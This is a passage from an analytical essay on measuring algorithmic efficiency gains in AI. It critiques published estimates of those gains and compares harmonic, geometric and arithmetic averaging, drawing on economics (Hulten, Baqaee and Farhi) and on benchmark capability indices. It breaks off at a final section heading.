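He read the 5 off the curves himself, and the period is wrong. The ordinary transformer in the chart uses GPT-3's design from 2020, not the original from 2017. The improved version draws on models from 2022 and 2023, so the fivefold gain took about three years, which is 1.7-fold a year. The chart also leaves out mixture of experts, better data, and the switch from Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's, since every model in it follows Chinchilla.

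Other details suggest that the 5-fold figure overstates the gain from new ideas. Transformer++ was trained with a peak learning rate five times GPT-3's, and in a separate comparison on another design, the new training recipe alone brought a large improvement. If GPT-3's learning rate was too low for models of this size (125 million to 1.3 billion parameters), part of the gain came from tuning rather than new ideas. Nesov's broader point still holds after the corrections, since 1.7-fold a year is far below 3-fold, but it applies only to changes in architecture and training settings.

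He also cites OLMo 2, where an apparent 2-fold gain disappeared. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model at four peak learning rates. The higher rates gave a lower loss early on, but the lower rates later overtook them, in one comparison only well after 200 billion tokens. The team then took each version at 300 billion tokens and finished its training by gradually lowering the learning rate to zero. The versions ended with the same loss, except that the one with the lowest rate lagged slightly. Two versions that trained on 2 trillion tokens before this last stage scored 73.8 and 73.9 on a set of nine tests.

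*2 OLMo 2 Furious* doesn't mention a 2-fold gain, so that figure is another of Nesov's interpretations, but the gain did disappear. One maths test still favoured the higher rate by 2.8 points, which the team says needs more study. Nesov admits that nobody expected the gain to be real. This is an example of a measurement error, not of a gain that wore off, but it matters for compounding because errors multiply too. If researchers overstate each of ten successive gains by 10 percent, the product is about 2.6 times the true value.

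### Replies to Nesov

A reply to Nesov is that most improvements keep working. Transformers still beat LSTMs at larger scales, and developers still use batch normalization and mixture of experts years after their invention. One critic also argues that a strong version of Nesov's view would make all algorithmic progress so far irrelevant to much more powerful AI, which is hard to believe. This refutes the strong version, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that *most* gains are temporary, since people remember the techniques that lasted.

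Another critic points to an appendix in which Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched three older ones:

| Model to match | Halving time of required compute | Gain per year | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 14.9 months | 1.7-fold | 2.87 to 3.06 |
| GPT-2 | 5.9 months | 4.1-fold | 2.79 to 2.93 |
| Gopher | 6.9 months | 3.3-fold | 1.87 to 2.32 |

The critic takes these comparisons as proof that gains can compound for at least three years. They are good evidence in principle because they compare old and new models at roughly the same performance instead of multiplying yearly gains.

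The matches vary in quality, however. Ho and colleagues estimate that loss falls with roughly the twentieth root of compute, which puts the two ends of Gopher's range about 75-fold apart in compute, far too wide for a match. GPT-2's range corresponds to less than 3-fold, so its result is more convincing. The appendix also says that required compute fell 5-fold to 100-fold "per year". That must be a mistake, with the figures actually covering the whole period from 2019 to 2023, since even 5-fold a year would mean a halving time of about five months. Ho and colleagues prefer their fitted formula, partly because these rates depend so much on which older model is chosen.

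Nesov answers that matching GPT-2 more efficiently may be weak evidence about progress in the most advanced models. In his view, an old technique contributes to frontier models only if developers can still use it in them and it improves abilities that matter now. If models come to learn most of their important skills through reinforcement learning, for example, a technique that improves text prediction may contribute less than it used to. Ho and colleagues share part of this concern, as they expect some innovations, such as particular tokenizers or hyperparameter settings, to lose their value as models grow.

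The two sides are partly arguing about different quantities. The cost of reaching an old capability can keep falling exponentially even as the same techniques help less and less with reaching the next one. The GPT-2 comparison is evidence about the cost of old capabilities, but forecasts of frontier AI depend on how much the techniques help with new ones.

### Byrnes's accounting

If gains of 3-fold a year compounded, it should be possible to list improvements that multiply to the total. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes tries this for language models in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which he heavily revised in February 2026. He stresses that he wrote it quickly and has never trained a large language model.

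Byrnes credits the transformer with a huge gain and treats the Chinchilla recipe as the correction of one old mistake. He estimates that everything else in the core learning algorithm has brought less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. The estimate is roughly a product of three factors:

- up to 3 for mixture of experts
- under 1.5 for five smaller changes that the MIT team behind *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* examined
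- a guess of 2 for tricks that the team left out, such as the Muon optimizer

The team's summary, *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, also reports a combined gain of less than 10-fold from most of the changes the team tested.

The 1.5 would be larger if Byrnes had multiplied the separate gains. The MIT team measured multipliers by reverting one component at a time. Even the four smallest have a product above 1.8, but reverting four components together reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33. Byrnes explains that the old parts worked well with each other, and so did the new ones. Putting one old part into a modern transformer therefore does more harm than its share of the total progress would suggest.

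He also separates out engineering work that fits training to particular chips. He guesses that this work might yield a 20-fold gain over a careless first attempt, but only about 3-fold over a version from many months later, when the easy improvements are already in place. The gain is limited because no program can use more than 100 percent of a chip, so a 10-fold gain after two years can't become 100-fold after four. A commenter, in a reply drafted largely by an AI model, put the share of chip capacity that large training runs use at 30 percent in 2019 and 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1 in 2024. Engineers have worked hard to keep this share from falling as chips get faster and clusters grow.

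Byrnes thinks this work leads to double-counting. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, sees the share drop to 40 percent and then restores it to 60. If it records the recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts the new chips at full value, it overstates its effective compute by a factor of 1.5. Byrnes suspects that something like this explains why Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that algorithmic gains are about 4-fold a year. Over seven years that would compound to 16,000-fold, which Byrnes finds absurd.

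Commenters objected that Amodei was describing the current rate. Amodei also cited an earlier estimate of 1.68-fold a year from his team's 2020 work, which compounds to only 38-fold over seven years. That estimate matches Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time, so it apparently comes from image classification. Byrnes doubts that progress was much slower in the past, when more easy improvements remained.

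To test his accounting, Byrnes uses nanochat, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains a model to GPT-2's level on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Karpathy puts the training cost at $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a drop of about 600-fold. Byrnes suggests that this drop combines factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for engineering and 8 for better data. He chose these factors so that they would multiply to 600, so the match shows only that his account is possible.

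The total is more informative than the split. Excluding the hardware factor, the gain is 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year, including data and engineering. A rate of 3-fold a year would have produced a gain of nearly 2,200-fold. But GPT-2 is small by current standards, so this comparison misses most of the benefit of techniques that work best at large scale.

Byrnes describes a few large one-off jumps, a slow trend that compounds, and several kinds of gain that run into limits or depend on buying better data. The main weakness of his count is that it omits some gains. A member of the MIT team pointed out that the team's study stops in 2023 and that later innovations are important. Byrnes also puts reinforcement learning for reasoning in a category he considers hard to express as efficiency. One commenter disagreed, because a small model with such training can match a larger one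 without it. That seems right, at least for tasks both models can do, so the 10-fold figure shouldn't be read as the total gain since 2018.

### Linked and direct comparisons

Researchers can estimate a long-run gain by comparing the first method directly with the last, or by linking many shorter comparisons. Published estimates do both:

| Estimate | Gain | How it connects old and new |
|---|---|---|
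| Hernandez and Brown, images, 2012–2019 | 44-fold | Direct, at AlexNet's accuracy |
| Hernandez and Brown, translation, 2014–2017 | 61-fold | Direct, one pair of systems |
| Nesov's reading of *Mamba*, about 2020–2023 | about 5-fold | Direct, same data for both |
| Ho and colleagues, appendix, 2019–2023 | 5-fold to 100-fold | Direct, with approximate matches |
| Ho and colleagues, main result, 2014–2023 | 22,000-fold | Linked by a fitted formula |
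| MIT team, LSTM to 2025 frontier | 21,400-fold | Linked, a product of three stages |

None of the direct comparisons shows a gain above 100-fold, while the linked estimates exceed 20,000-fold. The linked estimates may still be right, because they cover longer periods and much larger models, and a direct comparison can only use targets that the old method reached or could plausibly reach. But the largest figures depend on the assumption that successive gains multiply, which the direct comparisons don't test.

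The formula behind Ho and colleagues' main result assumes that gains multiply, so a 3-fold annual gain automatically becomes 9-fold after two years. Researchers can compare how well this formula and others fit the data, but that comparison can't directly show that a 2014 method would need 22,000 times more compute to match a 2023 one.

A formula based on the calendar year also assumes that newer models generally include the older improvements. A commenter on Byrnes's post gives a counterexample. Gopher, from 2021, used roughly a tenth of the compute of two model families from 2023 to reach the same score on a common-sense test. Byrnes suspects that the large collection of books in Gopher's training data explains at least part of this. Whatever the reason, the later developers lacked or did not use something that made Gopher efficient.

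Nesov doubts that a multiplier between 2014 and 2025 means much, because 2014 methods could not produce anything comparable to a modern model even with modern amounts of compute. Within the transformer era, he thinks researchers could test the gain directly by training old and new recipes on the same data, giving each its best balance of model size and amount of data, and finishing both runs properly before comparing them.

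## Ways to average unequal gains across domains

To quote one efficiency figure for AI, a forecaster would have to average the gains across domains, even if they knew the gain in every domain and knew that each one compounds. The usual averages can differ several-fold, and the right one depends on what the figure is for. In the simplest case, models are trained separately for each domain, so compute spent on a Go program does not improve translation.

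### The compute saved on a fixed set of models

Suppose a lab trains one set of models with old methods and then wants to reproduce exactly the same set with new ones. Let C be the total compute the old methods need, and let s_d be the share of it that goes to domain d. The new methods reach the same performance in that domain with A_d times less compute, so the new total is

C × Σ (s_d / A_d)

where Σ means adding up over all the domains. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the efficiency multiplier for the whole set:

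A = 1 / Σ (s_d / A_d)

Dividing the total compute needed before the gains by the total needed after them gives a weighted harmonic mean of the gains. This uses only the two totals, so it requires no judgement about how important each domain is. Low gains pull the average down strongly because the domains that improve least account for most of the compute still needed.

The same number also comes out of an ordinary weighted average, provided that the weights are the domains' shares of the *new* bill. Call these shares w_d. Each one is the domain's new compute divided by the new total, which works out as w_d = A × s_d / A_d. Multiplying by A_d and adding up gives

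Σ (w_d × A_d) = A × Σ s_d = A

because the old shares add up to 1. So the harmonic mean goes with old shares and the arithmetic mean with new shares, and mixing them up causes large errors. Take two domains that each used half of the old compute and gained 4-fold and 100-fold. The lab's bill falls by a factor of 7.7. After the change, the domain with the 4-fold gain takes 96 percent of the compute, and an arithmetic mean with the new shares also gives 7.7. An arithmetic mean with the old shares gives 52, which is nearly seven times too high.

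Forecasters also have to update each domain's share of compute when they multiply gains from successive periods. Suppose two domains start with equal shares. One gains 4-fold in the first year and nothing in the second, while the other gains nothing and then 4-fold. After two years every model needs a quarter of the old compute, so the true gain is 4. The harmonic mean for the first year is 1.6, and the domain that hasn't improved then takes 80 percent of the compute. That makes the second year's gain 2.5, and 1.6 × 2.5 = 4. If the forecaster kept equal shares in both years, the second year's gain would also be 1.6, and the product would be 2.56.

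### Old and new bundles

If a lab uses 100 units of compute each on images, translation and Go, and efficiency then rises 25-fold, 61-fold and 8-fold respectively, reproducing the old models takes 4 + 1.6 + 12.5 = 18.1 units instead of 300, a 16.5-fold reduction. This figure assumes the lab trains the same models again, which labs rarely do once methods improve.

If the lab instead keeps using 100 units in each domain, it can train 25 image classifiers, 61 translation systems and 8 Go programs for every one it trained before. The old methods would need 2,500 + 6,100 + 800 = 9,400 units to do this, or 31.3 times the lab's budget of 300 units.

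Both figures are correct, and they differ because the bundles of models differ. Economists have the same problem when they measure price changes. A Laspeyres index tracks the cost of the goods people used to buy, and a Paasche index tracks the cost of the goods they buy now. People tend to buy more of whatever has become cheaper, so the Paasche index usually shows the larger fall in prices. If we treat the compute needed per model as its price, 16.5 is the inverse of the Laspeyres index and 31.3 is the inverse of the Paasche index. The Fisher index, a common compromise, is the geometric mean of the two and gives a gain of 22.8-fold here.

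New capabilities are a problem for both Laspeyres-type and Paasche-type averages, and no choice of weights fixes it. A Laspeyres-type average uses the old bundle, which can't include a model that nobody knew how to train, so it ignores the gain that made the model possible. A Paasche-type average includes that gain, but if old methods would need an astronomical amount of compute to match the new model, that gain outweighs all the others.

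### Four averages of the same three gains

Hernandez and Brown report gains of 25-fold for images over about six years, 61-fold for translation over about three years, and 8-fold for Go over about one year. A proper average would need gains over the same period, but there is no long-run rate for Go to convert with, so the example below ignores the difference. It gives each domain equal weight and multiplies the result by 300,000, the growth in the largest training runs used in the original estimate of 7.5 million.

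| Average | Gain | Times 300,000 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest gain | 8 | 2.4 million | How much does output grow if it needs all three domains in fixed proportions and compute can't move between them? |
| Harmonic mean | 16.5 | 5.0 million | How much less compute does the old bundle need, if each domain took a third of the old compute? |
| Geometric mean | 23.0 | 6.9 million | How much does output grow if a 1 percent gain in any domain always adds the same percentage to it? |
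| Arithmetic mean | 31.3 | 9.4 million | How much more compute would old methods need for the new bundle, if each domain takes a third of the new compute? |

The original estimate of 7.5 million used only the gain for images, so a different gain for translation or Go would have changed all the means but not the estimate. It falls between the geometric and arithmetic means by coincidence, which doesn't make it a good average.

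### Weighting by compute

Equal weights are convenient but arbitrary. For the compute saved on a bundle, the right weights are each domain's actual share of the compute, and these shares are extremely unequal. AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, and Seq2Seq, the old translation system, took 4 × 10¹⁹. The 300,000-fold ratio between AlphaGo Zero and AlexNet implies about 1.5 × 10²³ for AlphaGo Zero, and a calculation accompanying the 2021 forum post *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* puts it at roughly 2 × 10²³. On either figure, Go accounts for more than 99.9 percent of the compute, and the weighted harmonic mean is 8.0.

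The compute-weighted mean equals the lowest gain only by coincidence. If Go had gained 1,000-fold, the mean would be close to 1,000. Weighting by compute effectively turns an estimate for AI into an estimate for Go, the domain in this example with the least-known long-run rate. If efficiency in Go rose another 3-fold, the mean would be 24 and the product 7.2 million. If Go repeated its 8-fold gain every year for six years, its total gain would be about 260,000-fold, and the mean would exceed 100,000 even if the other two domains gained nothing more.

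The result also depends on the bundle's year. If the bundle contains only that year's record-setting run, the gain is 25 for 2012 (AlexNet) and 8 for 2017 (AlphaGo Zero). A bundle of every model trained in a given year would be less lopsided, since it would include many smaller runs in images and language, but few developers publish the compute data it would require.

### The dispute over computer benchmarks

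Computer engineers argued about the same averages in the 1980s, when they compared machines by running several programs on each and reducing the results to one score. In *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986), Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean for scores expressed relative to a reference machine, and warned that the arithmetic mean of such scores leads to mistaken conclusions.

Suppose machine A is ten times as fast as machine B on one program and ten times as slow on another. Relative to A, B's running times are 10 and 0.1. Their arithmetic mean is 5.05, so B looks about five times slower than A, but using B as the reference makes A look about five times slower than B. The geometric mean is 1 whichever machine is the reference, which makes it attractive for effective compute, where every multiplier depends on a reference algorithm.

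Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, accepted that the geometric mean is consistent but called it "consistently wrong". He thought a machine should ultimately be judged by how long it takes to finish a given amount of work. His example has two programs of 100 million operations each. The mean speeds below are in millions of operations per second.

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
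|---|---|---|---|
| Time for program 1 | 1 second | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Time for program 2 | 1,000 seconds | 100 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Total time | 1,001 seconds | 110 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Arithmetic mean speed | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean speed | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean speed | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

Computer 1 is ten times as fast as Computer 3 by the arithmetic mean, yet it takes 25 times as long to finish. Computers 1 and 2 are equally fast by the geometric mean, although one takes nine times as long as the other. Only the harmonic mean agrees with the total time, because it equals total operations divided by total time.

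An efficiency multiplier is a kind of speed because it measures how much old-method compute one unit of new-method compute can replace. Smith's argument therefore also applies to the compute needed for a fixed set of models. He also points out that the harmonic mean obeys Amdahl's law, which limits how much speeding up one part of a job can speed up the whole. If one of two equally weighted programs stays at a speed of 1 while the other rises to 1,000, the harmonic mean rises only to about 2, while the geometric mean rises to about 32 and the arithmetic mean to about 500. Similarly, if half of a lab's compute goes to a domain with no efficiency gain, gains elsewhere can't reduce the total compute it needs by more than half.

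*Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook supplement, adds that with three or more computers there is in general no workload whose running times match the geometric mean. It recommends measuring a real workload and weighting each program by how often people run it. This is good advice when the workload is fixed, but the geometric mean has another justification when people change what they do as costs fall.

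### Hulten's theorem

Economists have long had to combine productivity gains from industries as different as farming and electronics. Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, proved a rule for doing so that the economist Evsey Domar had proposed in 1961:

growth of total productivity = Σ (λ_i × growth of productivity in industry i)

Here λ_i is industry i's sales divided by the value of all final output. The rule holds in a competitive economy where doubling every input doubles output. Using it doesn't require knowing how the industries are connected, because prices and sales already contain that information.

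The weights can add up to more than 1 because industries sell to each other. Suppose a mill sells flour worth 50 to a bakery, and the bakery sells bread worth 100 to households. Final output is 100, so the bakery's weight is 1 and the mill's is 0.5. If both become 1 percent more productive, total productivity rises by 1.5 percent. According to Hulten, the mill's extra flour lets the bakery produce more, on top of the bakery's own improvement.

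Syrquin (1987), in *Growth accounting with intermediate inputs and the transmission of technical change*, considers this magnification more illusory than real. The total can also be an average with weights that add up to 1 if each industry's gain is measured relative to the value it adds instead of its sales. In the example, the bakery adds only 50 of value to the flour it buys, so a 1 percent gain on its sales is a 2 percent gain on the value it adds. Each industry adds half of the total value, so the average of the bakery's 2 percent and the other industry's 1 percent is again 1.5 percent. Syrquin and Hulten get the same total, but combining sales weights with gains in value added gives the wrong one. A similar mistake is possible in AI if one domain's models produce training data for another.

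When each domain trains its own models and sells only to final users, the weights add up to 1. If they also stay constant, Hulten's rule adds up growth rates with fixed weights, so the logarithm of the total gain is a weighted average of the logarithms of the separate gains. This makes the total gain a weighted geometric mean, which is 23.0-fold with a third of the spending in each domain. The geometric mean is the right average when users always spend the same fraction of their budget on each domain, even if no fixed workload matches it.

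### Why the theorem fails for large gains

Hulten's rule is exact only for very small changes. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, Baqaee and Farhi (2019) compare Walmart with electricity production, each with sales of about 4 percent of US GDP. Hulten's rule implies that equal shocks to the two would have the same effect on the economy, but a large loss of electricity would clearly do much more damage. As electricity became scarce, its price and its share of spending would rise, so the original 4 percent would no longer be the right weight. Allowing for this kind of effect raises their estimate of the damage from the oil shocks of the 1970s from 0.23 to 0.61 percent of world output.

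The effect depends on how easily users can replace one product with another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, θ. At θ = 0, users need every product in fixed proportions. At θ = 1, they spend a constant share of their budget on each one. At very high values, they switch entirely to whichever is cheapest.

Baqaee and Farhi give exact formulas for a simple economy in which workers either can or can't move between industries. The formulas work equally well with compute in place of workers. If the compute in each domain is fixed, the combined gain is

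A = [Σ s_d × A_d^((θ−1)/θ)]^(θ/(θ−1))

where s_d is the domain's share of spending before the change. If compute can move freely, it is

A = [Σ s_d × A_d^(θ−1)]^(1/(θ−1))

With the three gains from the worked example and equal starting shares, the formulas give:

| Elasticity θ | Compute can't move | Compute moves freely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 16.5 |
| 0.5 | 16.5 | 19.4 |
| 1 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| 2 | 27.2 | 31.3 |
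| Infinite | 31.3 | 61 |

All four averages are special cases of these two formulas. The lowest gain is correct only if every domain is indispensable and compute can't move between them. Output then grows 8-fold, as Go does, and the extra progress in images and translation doesn't raise it. If every domain is indispensable but compute can move, the lab shifts it towards Go, whose share rises from 33 to 69 percent, while images fall to 22 percent and translation to 9. Effective compute then grows 16.5-fold in all three domains. Baqaee and Farhi describe this as reinforcing "weak links", and it explains why a slow domain holds the others back much less when resources can move. If the domains are perfect substitutes and compute can move, the lab puts all of it into translation and gains 61-fold.

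In the formulas, output in a domain is proportional to effective compute. That assumption is reasonable if output means the number of models of a given quality, but not if it means the quality of a single model. Error falls only slowly as compute grows, so an average gain of 16.5-fold in effective compute doesn't make models 16.5 times as good.

For moderate differences between domains, Baqaee and Farhi's results lead to a useful approximation when compute can move:

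ln A ≈ mean of ln A_d + ½ × (θ − 1) × variance of ln A_d

The mean and the variance both use the starting shares as weights. At θ = 0 the approximation gives 16.3 for the worked example, close to the exact 16.5. Under the approximation, all the averages agree if every domain gains equally, and they differ more as the gains spread further apart. If each domain improves at a steady rate, the mean of the logarithms grows in proportion to time, but the variance grows with the square of time. The choice of average therefore matters far more in long forecasts than in short ones.

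Suppose efficiency doubles every year in one domain and triples every year in another, with equal starting shares. After one year, the harmonic mean is 2.4 and the arithmetic mean is 2.5, so the choice between them makes little difference to a forecast. After ten years, the harmonic mean is about 2,000, the geometric mean about 7,800 and the arithmetic mean about 30,000.

A lab that reproduces the original bundle would by then use 98 percent of its compute on the slower domain, and its overall gain would be growing only slightly faster than twofold a year. Economists call the equivalent effect in an economy Baumol's cost disease. Industries with slow productivity growth take a rising share of spending, which lowers average productivity growth. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that such effects reduced total US productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points.

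### Weights for three purposes

For budgeting compute, the best weights come from a list of the models a lab plans to train. The lab can weight each model's gain by the compute it would need with old methods and take the harmonic mean, or by the compute it needs with new methods and take the arithmetic mean. Some gains depend on scale, so the lab should use the gain for the size of run it is planning. A lab with such a list may not need an average, because it can add up the new compute requirements. The average is mainly useful to outsiders who know roughly how compute is divided but not how much each run needs.

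Forecasts of economic output need weights based on what users spend, which can be very different from compute shares. AlphaGo Zero took far more compute than any translation system of its time, but we can't infer from this how much people would pay for better Go programs. The geometric mean weighted by spending shares is a reasonable starting point. It is probably too high for broad industries, since the studies that Baqaee and Farhi cite find elasticities of substitution well below 1, and sometimes close to 0, for the inputs that industries buy from each other. It is probably too low for competing firms in the same industry, because customers can easily switch between them.

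The elasticity θ makes a large difference when a small industry improves a lot. Suppose an industry with 2 percent of spending becomes 25 times as productive and workers can move freely. Total output rises by 2 percent if θ is 0, by 7 percent if θ is 1 and by 48 percent if θ is 2. Even this example overstates AI's effect, because a 25-fold gain in training efficiency doesn't make the industries that use the models 25 times as productive. Total output may also be the wrong target. In the newsletter *Philosopher Count*, Philip Trammell criticises the habit of using real GDP to judge how far AI has transformed the economy, since GDP can fail to track prosperity.

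For automated research, the natural weights are the shares of a project's time spent on each task, and the gains should be speedups in those tasks, not savings in training compute. If one team does the tasks in sequence, the overall speedup is the weighted harmonic mean of the task speedups. For example, if a project spends half its time on writing code and half on waiting for experiments, and AI makes the coding 25 times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.9 times as fast. If separate teams or machines handle the tasks in parallel and can't take over each other's work, the slowest task determines the project's speed, and the lowest gain is the better guide. Both measures may underestimate the speedup over longer periods, because researchers can choose projects that rely more on the tasks AI has sped up.

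Tasks that nobody has measured are a more serious problem for this kind of forecast. If the three gains in the worked example were speedups in three equally time-consuming research tasks, the overall speedup would be their harmonic mean, 16.5. But if those tasks take up only 90 percent of the time and AI doesn't speed up the other 10 percent at all, the overall speedup is 6.5.

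## When one model serves many tasks

A lab that trains separate models for images, translation and Go has to divide its compute among them. If it instead uses 10²⁵ FLOP to train one general model, such as a large language model, all of that compute contributes to both the model's coding ability and its translation ability. Economists call this joint production. The usual example is sheep, which produce both wool and mutton from the same feed.

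A single model therefore has no separate domain shares of compute to use as weights. The earlier gains were 25-fold for images, 61-fold for translation and 8-fold for Go, and they averaged 16.5-fold for three separate models that took equal compute. A lab with one model has to match the old model even in Go, where the gain was smallest, so it can cut compute only 8-fold. The new model would then beat the old one at images and translation, an improvement that the 8-fold figure doesn't include. If the lab cared only about translation, its gain would be 61-fold.

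Even when one model serves many tasks, labs still choose how much of its training data is code or maths and which skills to target in post-training. These choices are one reason the same model can gain much more in one ability than in another.

### The condition for a single multiplier

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, describe each model by a short list of capabilities instead of a single score. Within a model family, meaning models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, each capability grows with the logarithm of compute:

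S = θ × log C + ν

S, θ and ν each have one entry per capability. θ is how much each capability gains from more compute, and ν reflects how good the recipe is at each one. Performance on a task depends on a weighted sum of the capabilities, with weights β that differ between tasks. To compare model families, Ruan et al. calculate how many FLOP a Llama 2 model would need to match another model on a given task. This is effective compute for one task, with Llama 2 as the reference.

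Their formula shows when one multiplier is enough. If a new recipe changes ν but not θ, its multiplier on a task is given by

log A = [β · (ν_new − ν_old)] / [β · θ]

where the dots stand for weighted sums. A is the same for every possible task only if the change in ν is proportional to θ. In other words, a better recipe must improve the capabilities in the same proportions as extra compute does.

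Suppose ten times the compute adds 1 point of general knowledge and 0.5 points of programming skill, and a new recipe adds 0.3 and 0.6 points. On a task that needs only knowledge, the recipe is worth 10^0.3, or about 2, times the compute. On a task that needs only programming, it is worth 10^(0.6/0.5), or about 16, times the compute. On a task that weighs the two equally, it is worth about 4 times the compute.

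### How the Rosetta Stone index gets one number

Researchers need a single measure of a general model's performance to get a single multiplier for it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, builds one from published test results. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on one scale even if they never took the same tests.

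The team starts by giving each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. The team fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The units are arbitrary, so the team set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 2.65. The fit uses no information about compute or release dates.

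Compute comes in at the next step:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the return on extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The team estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and got an average of 0.168. Multiplying compute by ten therefore adds about 0.39 units of capability.

With k fixed, the formula gives a value of b for every model whose compute is known. Among the most capable models at each date, leaving out distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly efficiency gain is then

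e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

so the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year in total, so b accounts for slightly more than half of the improvement and larger training runs for most of the rest.

The estimate is very sensitive to k, which comes from only twelve models. The Llama 2 models have a k of 0.20, which implies a 4-fold gain a year, while the Llama 3.1 models have a k of 0.12, which implies 20-fold. The team is suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. It also tried several other methods:

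| Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Models with the best b at each date, instead of the most capable | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| Distilled models included | 5-fold | 2 to 40 |
| k from all models, most capable at each date | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| k from all models, best b at each date | 3.5-fold | 2.6 to 4.8 |
| One regression on compute and date | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
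| Direct comparison of models with similar capability | 10-fold (median) | 2 to 400 |

The two estimates that take k from all models are probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, so some of the improvement from recipes is counted as coming from compute. For the same reason, the regression on compute and date doesn't separate the two effects well. Direct comparison doesn't need k, but each comparison relies on a handful of models. The closest equivalent in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is the median of 16-fold.

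Most of these methods also assume that progress raises b and leaves k unchanged. An appendix considers the alternative that progress raises k, which would make the line steeper and the multiplier grow with compute. The team had too few frontier models trained with very different amounts of compute to test this, but it did estimate how fast capability rose at 19 fixed compute budgets. The rate was 1.6 units a year near 10²³ FLOP, between 0.1 and 0.9 at intermediate budgets, and 1.2 near 4 × 10²⁶. Each estimate is based on only 3 to 10 models, so the lack of a clear pattern is not good evidence against a change in slope.

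### What a single capability score assumes

In the Rosetta Stone formulas, compute and b both affect benchmark scores only through capability. If a new recipe raises b by Δ, its predicted score on *every* benchmark equals the old recipe's score with e^(Δ/k) times the compute. The common multiplier is therefore an assumption of the model, and the fit will produce one even if the true multipliers differ greatly between benchmarks.

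Suppose a new recipe is worth ten times the compute in maths but gives no gain in creative writing. If half the benchmarks test maths and half test writing, and all are equally informative, the model's fitted capability will be about halfway between its maths and writing capabilities. The compute multiplier will be about √10, or 3.2. If three-quarters of the benchmarks test maths, the multiplier will be about 5.6, although the recipe is the same.

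The index is roughly a weighted geometric mean of the gains on individual benchmarks. A benchmark counts more if its slope is steep and the model scores near the middle of its range. Nobody chose these weights to reflect how useful each ability is. The team notes that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without changing any questions.

The team accepts that one number can't fully describe a model and chose the assumption for simplicity. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the number predicts scores with an average R² of 0.81 (1 would be a perfect fit). But several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, where models guess where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

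### How much one factor explains

Principal component analysis is a less restrictive test. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. If one capability drives all the scores, the variation left after the first component should be mostly noise.

Ruan and colleagues analysed test scores from 77 language models, spanning 21 families, that had not been post-trained. The first component of these scores, roughly an average of all the tests, explains nearly 80 percent of the variation, and the first three explain about 97 percent. The second emphasises maths and code, and the third mainly reflects programming. They used all three components for their predictions because this generally worked best. They also cite Ilić, who found that one factor explains 85 percent of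 performance, and Burnell and colleagues, who needed three factors to explain 82 percent.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component captures only about half the variation in scores, and the second is borderline significant. Models score high on the second component if they are good at multi-step work with software but relatively poor at vision and advanced maths. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models are all versions of Claude.

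The disagreement is partly about which tests and models to include. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that factor analysis needs a set of tests broad enough to cover the relevant abilities, and that the conflicting results show existing studies lack one.

Another analysis by Epoch AI compares how benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73 (1 would mean identical rankings). It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates inflates these figures. A model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test, which makes the rankings look more alike.

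A set of scores can have a large first component even if a general efficiency multiplier is inaccurate on individual tasks. Suppose general effective compute varies across models with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude. On any one task, a model's effective compute also differs from its general level, with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, or about a factor of 3. The general factor then explains 1.5² / (1.5² + 0.5²), or 90 percent, of the variation, even though a general multiplier is typically wrong by a factor of 3 on a given task.

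### Post-training gains by task

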